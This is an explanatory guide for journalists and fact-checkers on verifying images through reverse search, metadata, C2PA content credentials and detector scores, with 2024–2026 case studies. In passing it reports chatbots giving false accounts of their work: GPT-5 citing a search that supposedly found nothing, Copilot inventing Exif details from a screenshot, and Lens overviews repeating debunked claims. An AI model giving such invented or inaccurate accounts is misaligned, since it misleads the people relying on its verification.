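# Detecting AI-generated and digitally altered images: the forensic techniques, how reliable they are, and how to explain their results to the public

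## What an image check can establish

Image authentication means checking whether a picture is a true record of the scene it appears to show. Picture editors and fact-checkers do this for the news, forensic examiners do it for the police and the courts, and computer scientists build software for all of them. The work is much older than AI, because people have retouched and miscaptioned photographs since photography began. Image generators, which produce pictures from written descriptions, have made it harder. They can create what looks like a press photograph of an event that never happened, remove a car from a real picture, or put a new face into it.

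The question "Is it fake?" combines several questions. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Image Authentication*, guidance from a US group of digital-forensics specialists, separates authentication from integrity and content analysis. Integrity concerns whether a file is unchanged since somebody collected it. A hash, a short number computed from a file's contents, can settle that, but it can't show that the image was authentic when it was collected. Content analysis covers where the scene is and what happened in it. Many of the pictures that people call fake are genuine images with the wrong place or events attached to them.

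### Five pictures, five problems

In October 2026, protests in France over education spending and the cost of living turned into riots, and false pictures appeared within days. One showed an elderly couple in their underwear, supposedly after rioters had stripped and robbed them. In *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake* (2026), a check for the Australian news agency AAP, Summers found an invisible watermark, a signal that some generators hide in the pixels of every image they make. A model had produced the whole picture, and the couple did not exist.

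A second picture seemed to show a woman from the riots holding a "Refugees welcome here" sign. It also carried a watermark, but this showed only that an AI tool had processed the file, not what the tool had changed. Lead Stories' *Image Of Woman With 'Refugees Welcome Here' Sign* (2026) identified the change by tracing the picture to the original in a stock-photo archive. The original dates from June 2016 and shows a demonstration near the French embassy in London, where the person in the blue sweater is somebody else. The viral version is therefore a locally edited image, a genuine photograph in which someone has changed part of the scene.

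Other footage from the same week was real but falsely captioned. *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* (Lee and Summers, 2026) traced a video of looters emptying a sports shop to Los Angeles in November 2023, where local television had reported the raid. A clip said to show street vendors selling looted goods came from Madrid, and its earliest known post was five days before the riots. Examining the pixels could not have exposed either clip, because the false claims were about when and where the events took place.

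An AI-enhanced image is a genuine photograph that an AI tool has sharpened, relit or enlarged. At an election-night event in Michigan in November 2026, the reporter Olivia Reingold photographed a woman's designer shoes and bag. Several outlets noticed that both had details which the real products lack, and Reingold then said that she had used a chatbot to brighten and sharpen the picture. According to The A.V. Club's *Free Press journalist unashamedly admits she "sharpened" anti-El-Sayed photo with ChatGPT* (2026), she added that her observation still held because the woman really wore those brands. She may be right, but the processed picture is poor evidence for it because the tool had invented some of the details by which a viewer would recognise a brand.

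In the fifth case, by contrast, Ro Khanna, a member of the US Congress, posted a picture of his father watching football that carried an AI watermark. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) reports his explanation that he had used AI to blur the family photographs in the room. He posted another version with those photographs blocked out, and it had no watermark. The original watermark correctly showed that an AI tool had processed the file, but it misleadingly suggested that AI had invented the scene.

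The size of an edit doesn't show how much it matters. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a collection of circulating images for testing detection software, includes a photograph that somebody submitted as proof of having cleared a fire hazard. Two parked vehicles had been edited out, but most of the scene was as the camera had recorded it. A photograph can also mislead without any editing if someone rearranges the scene before taking it. This kind of staging leaves no trace in the file, and SWGDE recommends comparing the picture with the real place or with other pictures of it.

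Researchers differ on where to draw the line between genuine and fake images, which matters for every error rate they publish. Yu and colleagues tell the chatbots they test to count AI enhancement as AI. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025), another test collection, puts photographs with AI-based enhancement among the genuine ones, reasonably, because modern devices produce such pictures. If a detector flagged an enhanced phone photo as AI, the result could count as correct in the first study and as a false alarm in the second.

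### How a camera makes a photograph

A camera's sensor is a grid of cells that measure the amount of light but not its colour, so manufacturers cover the grid with a mosaic of colour filters. *Source Camera Attribution of Multi-Format Devices* (2019) describes the most common layout, in which each 2×2 square of cells has two green filters, one red and one blue. Each cell therefore measures only one of the three colours a finished pixel needs, and the camera estimates the other two from the surrounding cells, a step called demosaicing. As a result, two thirds of the colour values in an ordinary photograph are estimates, and because the mosaic repeats across the frame, neighbouring pixels depend on one another in a regular way.

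The measurements are also noisy. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) lists three sources of noise: the randomness inherent in detecting light, the heat of the cells, and the circuit that reads them out. Besides this random noise, each camera leaves a fixed pattern, called photo-response non-uniformity, because no two cells respond to light quite equally. The pattern recurs across pictures from the same camera, so an examiner can use it to link pictures to a common source.

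A dedicated chip in the camera turns the sensor's raw measurements into a pleasing picture within milliseconds, as *Mobile Computational Photography* (2021) explains. White balance multiplies each colour by a constant to correct for the tint of the light. Gamma correction replaces each brightness value *p* with *A* × *p*^γ, where γ lies between 0 and 1, which brightens dark tones far more than bright ones. *Non-Semantic Evaluation of Image Forensics Tools* (2021) traces how this processing changes the noise. In the raw measurements, noise grows steadily with brightness. Demosaicing correlates the noise of neighbouring pixels, and white balance scales it differently in each colour. After gamma correction, noise no longer grows steadily with brightness, because the curve is steepest in the shadows and magnifies the noise there. The relation between brightness and noise in the finished photograph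 therefore depends on the camera and its settings, and a piece pasted in from another picture will often have a different one.

The last stage is compression, usually into the JPEG format. The software cuts the picture into blocks of 8×8 pixels and rewrites each block's 64 values as the strengths of 64 standard patterns, which run from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. It then divides each strength by a step fixed for that pattern and rounds to a whole number. If the step is 10 and the strength is 37, the division gives 3.7, the file stores 4, and whoever opens the picture gets 40 back. Fine patterns get larger steps because the eye barely notices their loss, and most of their strengths round to zero and take up almost no space. A quality factor of up to 100 sets the steps, and a lower factor means coarser rounding. Compression smooths away some of the camera's noise and adds two regularities: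 strengths that are multiples of the step, and faint seams where the blocks meet.

### How a generator makes one

Many image generators are diffusion models. In training, a neural network learns to remove random noise that has been added to pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts with only noise and removes it step by step until an image remains, with the user's written description guiding each step. *InfGen* (2025) summarises the version that became standard, latent diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed code for the image instead of from its pixels.

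*High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the paper that set out the method, notes that working on every pixel takes enormous computing time. It therefore adds an autoencoder, a pair of networks that lets the model work on a small code instead. One network squeezes a picture into the code, and the other, the decoder, turns a code back into pixels. If the code is eight times smaller than the picture in each direction, each cell stands for 64 pixels, and the decoder has to supply any texture within them.

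A generated image doesn't come from a camera sensor, so it has no traces of a colour mosaic and its grain doesn't match any particular camera. It carries traces of the generator's decoder instead. When an editing tool with this kind of decoder changes one corner of a genuine photograph, it usually passes the rest through the autoencoder too. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu, 2026) shows that this leaves a faint trace over the whole picture, even outside the edited area.

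### What sharing does to a file

Checkers rarely get the original file from the camera or generator, and instead get a copy that a platform has processed. *Robust Image Identification for Double-Compressed JPEG Images* (2018) reports that platforms usually delete most of the metadata (the information stored beside the pixels, such as camera, time and editing software), rename the file, decode and recompress it, and shrink it if it is large. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* (2025) adds that platforms run enhancement filters before the final compression.

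Dell'Anna and colleagues measured the effect by uploading 60,000 images to each of three services and downloading them again. Facebook shrank any picture wider than 720 pixels to that width, X did the same at 1,200, and Telegram reduced the height to 800. X recompressed at a constant JPEG quality of 87 and Telegram at 85, while Facebook varied the quality between 61 and 92 from picture to picture and did the most damage. X left pictures of up to 768×768 pixels unchanged. These figures are from early 2025, for uploads through the services' programming interfaces, and platforms change their processing often, but they still show the scale of the effect. Facebook's rule reduces a 4000×3000 phone photo to 720×540, about 3% of its original pixels. Each remaining pixel is a blend of some thirty old ones, which removes most of the mosaic pattern and the camera's grain.

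A screenshot loses even more of the original, because it is a new picture of a screen, with the screen's resolution and none of the original's metadata. Screenshots and collages are common. Of the 600 AI images that Yu and colleagues collected, 126 had to be cropped out of a post or other surrounding material.

Sharing also creates marks that look like tampering. Cropping a JPEG and saving it again usually leaves two misaligned grids of 8×8 blocks in the file, as a forger's edit might. *Pay Less Attention to Deceptive Artifacts* warns that the seams between blocks are easy to mistake for signs of forgery. Missing metadata is even weaker evidence, because platforms strip it from everyone's pictures.

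### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector is software that scores how likely an image is to be AI-made, using only its pixels. The score usually runs from 0 to 1, and someone has to choose a threshold above which the result counts as "AI". Yu and colleagues use 0.5 for the specialised detectors in their tests.

The detection rate, which researchers call recall, is the share of fakes that a detector flags. The false-alarm rate, which researchers call the false-positive rate, is the share of genuine photographs that it wrongly flags. Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of genuine photographs accepted. The following example applies three thresholds to one run of an invented detector on 100 fakes and 100 genuine photographs.

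| Threshold | Fakes flagged (of 100) | Genuine photographs flagged (of 100) | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 30 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 10 | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 50 | 1 | 74.5% |

The detector and its scores are the same in every row, and only the threshold changes. Some genuine photographs score higher than some fakes, so any threshold that passes more genuine photographs also passes more fakes. The middle row has the best balanced accuracy but may still be the wrong choice. A newspaper about to accuse a photographer of fabrication would want the bottom row, where the detector falsely flags one genuine picture in a hundred. At that threshold it also misses half the fakes, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a picture is genuine. An editor who only wants to choose pictures for closer inspection might prefer the top row.

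Balanced accuracy is used because plain accuracy is easy to inflate. On a set of 95 genuine pictures and 5 fakes, software that labels every picture genuine would have an accuracy of 95% but a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as guessing. The chance that a picture is fake depends on both the software's score and the base rate, which is how common fakes are among the pictures being examined, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance.

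### Why the history comes first

A checker therefore first looks for the best copy of the picture and its earliest appearance, then for marks of origin such as a signed record or a watermark. Next, the checker examines the scene for impossibilities, then the file for traces of editing, and then runs a detector. Finally, the checker weighs the results together and tells readers what they show.

Evidence about a file's history is usually stronger than evidence from its pixels, mainly because pixel evidence weakens with every upload. The original 2016 London photograph remains in its archive with a date and a caption, however many times people recompress the altered version, and comparing the two shows exactly what changed. Pixel evidence is limited even in a good copy. SWGDE acknowledges that someone can alter a single image in ways that a trained examiner may not detect, and that nobody can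 prove the absence of manipulation, only judge it unlikely. Researchers who test detectors rank the evidence the same way. Yu and colleagues label a picture as AI-generated based on a creator's disclosure, an original, a visible generation mark or a published investigation, and use no detector to select their samples.

Marks of origin vary in how reliably they can validate an image. Microsoft's review of the field, *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* (2026), concludes that a cryptographically signed record from a secure system allows high-confidence validation, as does a watermark that links back to such a record. A fingerprint match, which finds similar pictures in a database, does not, though it can help a human investigator. Microsoft co-founded the body behind the signing standard and so has a stake in it, but its review also describes attacks that make authentic pictures look synthetic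 and synthetic ones look authentic. SWGDE notes that metadata can be missing or altered. GIJN's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* advises investigative journalists to aim for an assessment of probability and an editorial judgement, because definite identification is often impossible.

Starting with a picture's history can bias the rest of the check. Someone who already knows that the picture came from a notorious account will tend to see its shadows as odd. Forensic laboratories guard against this by keeping irrelevant background from the examiner and having a second person review the result, sometimes blind. A newsroom can easily arrange a similar second review by showing the picture without its story to a colleague who has not followed the case.

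## Find the best copy and the image's history

A checker usually starts with a forwarded copy, which is often one of the worst in circulation. The checker first saves the post as it stands, with its address and date, because people delete posts once others question them, and then looks for a better file.

How the checker saves that file can determine whether its metadata survives. *Social Media Sites Photo Metadata Test Results 2019* (2019), from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), the body responsible for the news industry's photo metadata standard, reports that Dropbox and OneDrive provided the original file through the download command, while a copy saved from the on-screen preview had lost its metadata. These services may have changed since, but the download button is still worth trying first. A larger copy gives every later test more data to analyze, but it isn't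 necessarily the original, since an AI tool may have enlarged a smaller copy.

### Searching for earlier copies

Fact-checkers ask whether anyone has used a picture before, who took it, when, where and why. They start with earlier use because an earlier copy often answers the other questions too. Tonglet, Moens and Gurevych (2024), in *"Image, Tell me your story!"*, collected 1,676 images that fact-checkers in India, Kenya and South Sudan had investigated, and 86% of the articles about them mentioned a reverse image search. One picture supposedly showed an Indian plane evacuating people from Kabul in 2021, but fact-checkers established that it showed a US plane in the Philippines in 2013.

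A reverse-image engine turns an uploaded picture into a digital fingerprint of its colours, shapes and textures and looks for matches in its database, as CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) explains. Unlike a hash, which changes completely if one pixel changes, this fingerprint changes only slightly when a platform shrinks or recompresses the picture, so a degraded copy can still lead to a clean one. It changes a lot when someone puts the picture in a collage or replaces half the scene. In those cases, cropping out the surrounding material and searching parts of the picture separately, such as the background without the people, can help because a locally edited image often keeps some area that still matches the original.

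No search engine covers the whole web. Tonglet and colleagues ran Google's search on pictures that fact-checkers had already traced to earlier copies, and it found matching pages for only 66.2% of them. Their software counted only pages whose text it could extract, so a person with a browser might do somewhat better. *Abstract Images Have Different Levels of Retrievability Per Reverse Image Search Engine* (2022) compared Baidu, Bing, Google and the Russian engine Yandex, and Yandex did best overall. That ranking may be out of date, but it is still worth trying several engines.

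Stills from video are harder to trace. *When Seeing Is Not Believing* (2026) took 16 frames from each manipulated video it tested and submitted them to Google Lens, Google's visual search tool. Lens found the source video in 26% of cases. AI models that searched by words and refined their queries as they went found it in up to 60%. Search engines index the cover pictures of videos but few of the frames inside them. If a picture looks like a video still, searching for the people, place and event by name may therefore work better than searching with the image.

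### What an earlier copy proves

A picture must be at least as old as its earliest known copy, so an old copy can disprove a claim that the picture shows a later event. In May 2026, people shared an image of a vast crowd as a view of the Unite the Kingdom march of 16 May. Others said it showed a Shakira concert on Copacabana Beach on 2 May. *Image of crowd doesn't show last weekend's Unite the Kingdom march* (2026), by the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact, reports that the image had been online since at least February, so both claims were false. The date could not show whether the crowd was real, but Full Fact also found a watermark from Google's AI tools.

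The date of a page may not be the date of the image, however. A website can add a new image to an old article or show recent pictures beside it, so the checker should open the page and confirm that the image was there on that date. Older copies may also exist that the search engine has not indexed.

When two versions of a picture exist, the checker also has to work out which was made from the other. On 12 April 2026, Sarah Pochin, a member of the UK Parliament for the party Reform UK, posted a campaign photograph of herself with local supporters who appeared to be white. Within hours, another version was circulating in which the supporters appeared to be Asian. Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online* (2026) traced it to the original on her Facebook and Instagram pages. Comparing the two showed what had changed, including the text on the leaflets,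 which had become nonsense.

The order of posting supported that conclusion but would not have been enough alone, because a forger can publish an altered picture before the photographer publishes the real one. In this case, the later version contained the nonsense text and a Google watermark, and a Reform UK official confirmed that it was fake. Full Fact traced the altered version to the earliest account it could find, which had shared similar alterations of photographs by another Reform MP, Lee Anderson. The account's history is useful background on the source, but it can't prove that the owner made the edit.

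### When the search finds nothing

An image that a generator made from scratch has no original. *AMMeBa* (2024), a survey of misinformation that fact-checkers had examined, gives this as the reason fact-checks of AI images less often include one. A search may still find the first post of an AI-generated image, where its maker sometimes explains how they made it. Tonglet and colleagues note that a fake used maliciously may have begun as an artist's harmless work.

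A search that finds no earlier copies can mean that the image is a new photograph, a new fake or an old picture that the engines missed. Chatbots have mistaken such a result for evidence of fakery. In 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University gave seven of them ten genuine agency photographs, and GPT-5 declared a Reuters picture from Gaza AI-generated partly because, it claimed, a thorough search had not found the picture in reputable outlets. Across the 280 queries in the test, CJR reports, only 14 answers gave the correct place, date and photographer. Newer models search better, but an empty search still doesn't show that an image is fake.

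### AI summaries above the search results

Google sometimes places an AI overview, a short model-written text, above the results of a Lens search. For *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (August 2025), Full Fact's staff ran Lens searches on stills from misleading videos they had already checked. For at least ten clips, the overviews did not identify the footage as inauthentic or included other false claims about it. In four cases they repeated claims that Full Fact had debunked.

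One video, supposedly of asylum seekers landing at Dover, appeared to come from a beach in Goa, India, but the overview described a pebble beach on the English coast. Another overview identified a plane taking off from Heathrow in May 2024 as the Air India aircraft that crashed in Ahmedabad in June 2025. Overviews for two stills taken moments apart from one clip of the video game Arma 3 described an anti-missile gun and a SpaceX rocket launch. Repeating the same search often changed the answer.

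Google told Full Fact, which has received funding from the company, that it could reproduce some of the errors and that the fault lay in the search results. The overview drew on those results, which included posts that paired the picture with a false caption. If so, the overview is least reliable when a false claim is spreading fast, because most pages that match the picture then repeat the claim. Full Fact chose clips it knew were misleading, so its findings don't give an error rate for ordinary searches, and Google may have improved the feature since. A checker can avoid the problem by skipping the overview, opening the matching pages and reading the oldest ones first.

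### Other photographs of the same event

Public events usually have several cameras, and an edit to one person's picture doesn't change the others. On 29 April 2026, John Swinney, Scotland's First Minister, posted a picture of himself with supporters of his party, the SNP, in front of a digital billboard. The writing on some of the signs was distorted, faces were blurred and a few bodies seemed to merge, and at least two dozen social media users asked whether AI had made it.

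Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* (2026) compared the suspect image with news agency photographs of the same press call in Edinburgh and with one that an SNP communications officer had posted. Those photographs showed a very similar scene, but the billboard was noticeably darker and the signs were perfectly legible. The event was therefore real, but the suspect image had been altered. The brighter billboard alone would have been weak evidence, since a longer exposure can brighten a screen, but no exposure setting garbles the lettering on a placard. The comparison couldn't identify the software that altered the image.

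A false picture may also resemble something that did happen. An AI-generated image of an Iranian footballer holding a pink school bag circulated before Iran's first match at the 2026 World Cup. The team had held up school bags that March in memory of the people killed at a school in Minab, so a search for the subject would have seemed to support the fake. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* compared the image with photographs of the five matches Iran had played that year and found that neither the kit nor the scene matched any of them.

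Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EviScene*, found the same difficulty when they built software to check whether the scene in a picture is true. Material about the right person or place often concerned another year or event. They tested AI models on 1,527 images, first with the images alone, then with web and image search as well. With search, GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy rose only from 76% to 78%, but the share of its answers that gave sufficient evidence for the verdict rose from 4% to 50%.

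Several agencies may hold copies of the same picture without any of them having checked it. In March 2026 the Dutch agency ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. According to Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *Fact check*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, an Iranian agency, SalamPix, supplied the pictures to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to other agencies' databases. *Der Spiegel* used one that had come through three German picture agencies, and DW found that it had also published SalamPix images. The pictures had passed through several reputable organisations but still had only one source. Photographs taken by different photographers from different positions are much better evidence, because a forger would have to make all of them agree.

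### Asking the person who posted it

The person who posted a picture may not have taken it, so the checker asks who did, where and when, and requests the original file along with the frames taken before and after it. These files are stronger evidence than the answers, because people can misremember or lie, and a series of frames from one camera is hard to fake.

Replies can also fail to answer the question. When Full Fact asked the SNP whether AI had edited the Swinney picture, a spokesperson said that the party had edited it quickly to enhance the billboard, which bright sunlight had obscured, and that the people were real. The comparison photographs support the claim that the people were real, but the party did not specifically answer the question about AI. Getting no reply is even weaker evidence, since people ignore reporters for many reasons.

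### What metadata can show

A camera writes technical data called Exif into each file, including the camera model, lens, exposure and time. The photographer or agency can add a caption, credit, copyright notice and location in fields defined by the IPTC standard. Since 2025, the standard has also had fields for the AI system and prompt used to generate a picture. "Properties" on a PC or "Get Info" on a Mac shows some of this data, and free metadata readers show more.

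Like other platforms, Facebook removes most of this data from uploads. IPTC found that Facebook has also written its own values into the file, and that one of them appeared to stay the same when another user uploaded the picture again. Such a value is a sign that a copy has passed through Facebook.

Publishers also lose metadata. IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026) describes a monthly survey of the lead pictures on news sites and says that both publishers and the delivery networks that automatically resize pictures strip the data. In September 2026, 89.3% of the images had no embedded metadata. The November results in IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) cover 7,350 images from 477 publishers, 377 of which had no IPTC metadata on any image sampled.

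Missing metadata is therefore weak evidence that a picture is fake. About 89% of the pictures on news sites lack it, so even if every fake lacked it too, its absence would raise the odds that a picture is fake by only about 12%. Some fakes do carry metadata, so the true effect is smaller.

Any metadata an image has is a lead to check against other evidence. IPTC's *Photo Metadata Research* tested programs that write and edit these fields, and they were free or cost less than about $150. Anyone can use such a program to give a generated image a camera model and a date. A camera's clock may also be wrong. Ordinary metadata doesn't show whether it has been changed, and signed records address this weakness.

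A checker also should not rely on a chatbot to read the data. In the Tow Center's test, Microsoft's Copilot reported Exif data from a screenshot of an earthquake photograph from Myanmar, although the screenshot contained none. CJR quotes its conclusion that a John Smith had taken the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow.

### The Princess of Wales photograph of March 2024

On 10 March 2024, Kensington Palace released a picture of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children, the first official photograph of her since her abdominal surgery in January. By that evening the Associated Press (AP), Getty, Reuters and AFP had withdrawn it. *Why news organizations retracted the Princess of Wales photo* (Melley, 2024) explains that AP did so after close study showed that Princess Charlotte's left hand did not line up with the sleeve of her sweater. AP did not suggest that the picture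 was a fake, but its rules permit cropping and minor toning but no digital alteration, not even red-eye removal.

The princess apologised the next day and said that she sometimes experimented with editing. ABC News then obtained the file that the palace had sent to the press. According to Kindelan (2024), in *Kate Middleton photo controversy*, its metadata listed a Canon 5D Mark IV camera and a 50mm lens, and showed that someone had processed the picture in Photoshop at 9:54 pm on 8 March and again at 9:39 am on 9 March. The metadata fitted her account but didn't identify the editor or the changes, and permitted toning in Photoshop could have left the same two entries. The misaligned sleeve showed that somebody had altered the scene.

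AFP's news director, Phil Chetwynd, said the agencies had no choice because the palace had not responded to requests for an explanation or the original (NZ Herald). He also admitted that AFP should never have validated the picture, and afterwards told staff to be more vigilant even with trusted sources (Good Morning America, *Kate Middleton photo fallout*). Hany Farid, a digital-forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, found minor manipulation and no evidence of AI generation. He thought it most likely that someone had retouched a detail such as a stain, or that the camera had merged several frames so that everyone was smiling. The unedited photograph could have shown which explanation was right, but the palace would not release it (Melley and Lawless, 2024, *Kate, Princess of Wales, apologizes for editing family photo*).

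## Check for a signed record of origin

Content Credentials hold the same sort of information as ordinary metadata, but they are cryptographically signed, so a checker can detect later changes. The standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry body whose steering committee includes OpenAI, Sony and Meta. Most copies that reach a checker lack this record, but looking for one takes a minute.

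### How the record works

The camera or program that makes a picture also makes the record, called a manifest. In C2PA's example of a photograph, the manifest contains statements called assertions, which give details of the camera, a thumbnail of the picture and a hash of the image data. The camera lists the assertions in a claim, with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should be able to use. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but nobody can use the public key to make a new signature. The camera then embeds the manifest in the image file.

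Verification software recomputes the hashes and checks the signature. If a forger paints a car out of the picture, the hash of the altered image no longer matches the recorded one. If the forger replaces the recorded hash, the assertion containing it no longer matches its own hash in the claim. If the forger corrects the claim as well, the signature fails, and making a new one requires the signer's private key.

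The forger could instead delete the whole record and sign a new one with a different key, so a checker also needs to know whose key it is. The checker can find this in a certificate, which is a signed statement from a recognised authority that a key belongs to a particular company or product. Secure websites rely on the same technology (C2PA, 2025). C2PA keeps a trust list of the authorities whose certificates it recognises, and a product gets a certificate under that list only after C2PA has evaluated it.

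The official terms are easy to misread. A manifest is "valid" if it hasn't changed since signing and its certificate was in date and has not been revoked. It is "trusted" only if the certificate also leads back to a trust list. A forger's home-made record could therefore count as valid, so a checker should also look for the signer's name.

Two trust lists are in use. *Trust lists*, a guide from the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes the standard, explains that C2PA froze the older, interim list on 1 January 2026 but that its existing certificates still count under the older rules. In February 2026 the public checking site, Verify, still used the interim list. It showed a name and signing time for signers on that list and a notice for all others. A new camera certified only under the newer list could have received that notice, so an unrecognised signer is a reason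 to try a second checking tool before suspecting the picture.

### From the camera to the news site

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that signs its files. Anyone who checks the original file will see the camera maker listed as the signer and a camera listed as the picture's origin. The wording depends on the software. In Google's photo app, a panel headed "How this was made" labels an ordinary shot from a Pixel 10 phone "Media captured with a camera" and identifies the signer with "Info by Google LLC".

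She then crops and brightens the picture in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the camera's record, copies it into a new manifest as an "ingredient", lists the edits, hashes the new version and signs. A checker sees the software company as the latest signer, with the camera's record beneath it. The checker can confirm that nobody has changed the file since the program saved it, but can no longer recompute the camera's hash, because the original pixels are not in the file. Instead, the checker relies on the result that the editing program recorded, and on a thumbnail of the earlier version if the manifest includes one. Comparing that thumbnail with the finished picture is a quick way to see whether the edit listed as a crop changed anything else.

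If she crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the old record may stay in the file with a hash that no longer matches. The checking software then reports a mismatch, which is not evidence of deception, because a harmless crop breaks the hash in the same way as a swapped face. She might then open the cropped file in a supporting program and save it again. The file now has a new, valid signature, and C2PA acknowledges that the new signer implicitly vouches for the unrecorded crop. A careful person therefore reads the whole chain and looks for a stage that failed its check, since the latest signature may be valid even if an earlier step is missing.

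The newspaper's publishing system shrinks the picture for the web and, if it supports the standard, signs it again. A reader who downloads that file sees the newspaper as the latest signer. The newspaper can also include its caption in the signed record, which shows that the newspaper supplied the caption but not that the caption is true.

A picture loses its signed record when somebody takes a screenshot of it or posts it on a platform that strips the record. The checker then finds nothing, just as with a picture that was never signed. Some publishers and generators therefore add an invisible watermark or store a fingerprint of the picture, which software can use to find a copy of the record in an online database. A fingerprint also matches near-duplicates, so the recovered record may belong to the original when the checker has an altered version. The checker has to compare the two pictures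 by eye.

C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether to distrust media without credentials. The record is optional, and Android Authority found in a 2025 test on a Pixel 10 that it is easy to remove.

### What a valid signature proves

A trusted signature proves which company or product signed the file and that nobody has changed the file since. It seldom identifies the photographer, so a journalist who needs to know who took the picture still has to ask. The core standard leaves out personal identity to protect privacy. Lynch and Hanna (2025), writing for Google, describe a certificate system in which nobody can link a Pixel photo to its owner or to the owner's other pictures, so the signatures on two photos don't show whether they came from the same phone.

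The signature can also be dated. The signing program sends a hash of its data to a time-stamping authority, which returns the hash with a signed date. For the video of looters in Los Angeles that people passed off as French riots, a signed date of November 2023 in the file would have disproved the claim without any search, although it would not have identified the city.

A signature doesn't show that the scene was spontaneous or the caption correct. A camera will sign a staged photograph like any other, and it may also sign a photograph of a screen displaying an AI-generated image. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised the same objection to Apple's Reference Image, an iPhone 18 Pro mode that signs the data at the sensor. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* partly guards against photographs of screens with a 3D check that can verify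 that the subject was a real object with depth.

A record from an AI company has similar limits. OpenAI tells users of its public checking tool that a positive result shows the image came from OpenAI's tools, not that it is accurate, unedited or in its proper context. But a record can be more precise than a watermark because it can list separate actions and mark the ones that AI performed. A complete record could have shown that Ro Khanna's football picture was a photograph that AI had blurred in places, whereas the watermark alone left people to guess how AI had been used.

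### When the signer is wrong

Nikon (2025) announced an authenticity service for its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025. On 4 September the company confirmed a fault that the photographer Adam Horshack had found. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could make it sign a picture it had not taken. Within weeks Horshack had a signed copy of an AI-generated image of a pug flying an airliner. Because the copy was exact, a test for photographed screens would not have caught it.

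Nikon suspended the service and then invalidated every certificate it had issued. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the company told users that the credentials on their pictures could no longer serve as proof of provenance. This included photographers with genuine pictures, because nothing in the signatures distinguished those pictures from Horshack's pug image.

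After the certificates were withdrawn, a camera that already had one could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service. The checking tools did not look up withdrawn certificates by default, so they went on accepting the pug image. When Horshack switched the lookup on, his forgeries failed. He asked the developers of one widely used tool to make the lookup standard. heise online's *Photo news* also reported that other checking sites still accepted the forged images. A year later, in August 2026, Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted that the service was still off.

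Time-stamps were meant to make such lookups less necessary. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, a time-stamp lets a checker confirm that a signature was made before the certificate expired or was revoked. This helps if the signer was sound until a known date, such as the day a company's key was stolen, but not if a camera was faulty from the day it got its certificate, because the bad signatures it made before the revocation still pass the check.

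The second failure involved Google's Pixel Camera app, which has the highest security rating that C2PA's testing programme defines. In *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality*, Buchanan (2026) got an AI-generated image signed as an unedited photograph from the app, and YouTube showed the label "captured with a camera" on a video he had forged. A camera signature is still strong evidence for an ordinary picture, since few people would take the trouble to forge one, but these two cases show that it is not close to proof. Forgers have far more reason to try with a picture that could bring down a minister or start a riot, so for such a picture a newsroom should also ask for the frames taken just before and after it and look for other photographers' pictures of the event.

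### Who signs

According to The Phoblographer, Leica's cameras sign photographs with a dedicated chip, Sony's need a licence and Nikon's use a certificate from the cloud. Sony now sells its service to individual photographers as well as news organisations, but only for still pictures. Google's Pixel 10 phones use the C2PA standard to sign every photograph taken with the built-in camera app, and Samsung has also adopted the standard. Apple uses its own signing system, so a tool that reads only C2PA records will not recognise an iPhone's Reference Image.

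Signing at the camera predates the current wave of AI images. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that his human-rights organisation, WITNESS, began building such tools about fifteen years ago because people were dismissing real footage from places such as Syria as fake. Even if forgers ignore the standard, a signature gives the person who filmed a real event evidence to show doubters.

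Several companies sign the images their AI generators produce, to disclose that they are AI-made. OpenAI has done so since 2024, and Google's Gemini and Adobe's Firefly also attach Content Credentials. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots can all destroy the record, so the company added an invisible watermark. News organisations can sign their images too. IPTC keeps a list of publishers whose certificates it has verified, including the agencies AFP and NTB and the broadcasters France Télévisions and RTÉ.

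### Whether platforms show the record

Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, tested the platforms in October 2025 by publishing 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five had promised to label such material. They labelled 169 of the posts, about a third.

Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 new images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the AI content, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Whether an item got a label depended on the generator, the platform and even the device used to upload it.

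Some of the failures began with the generator. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but its tool did not attach Content Credentials and used a field in the ordinary metadata instead. IPTC found that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read that field, so they missed some Meta images that Instagram recognised.

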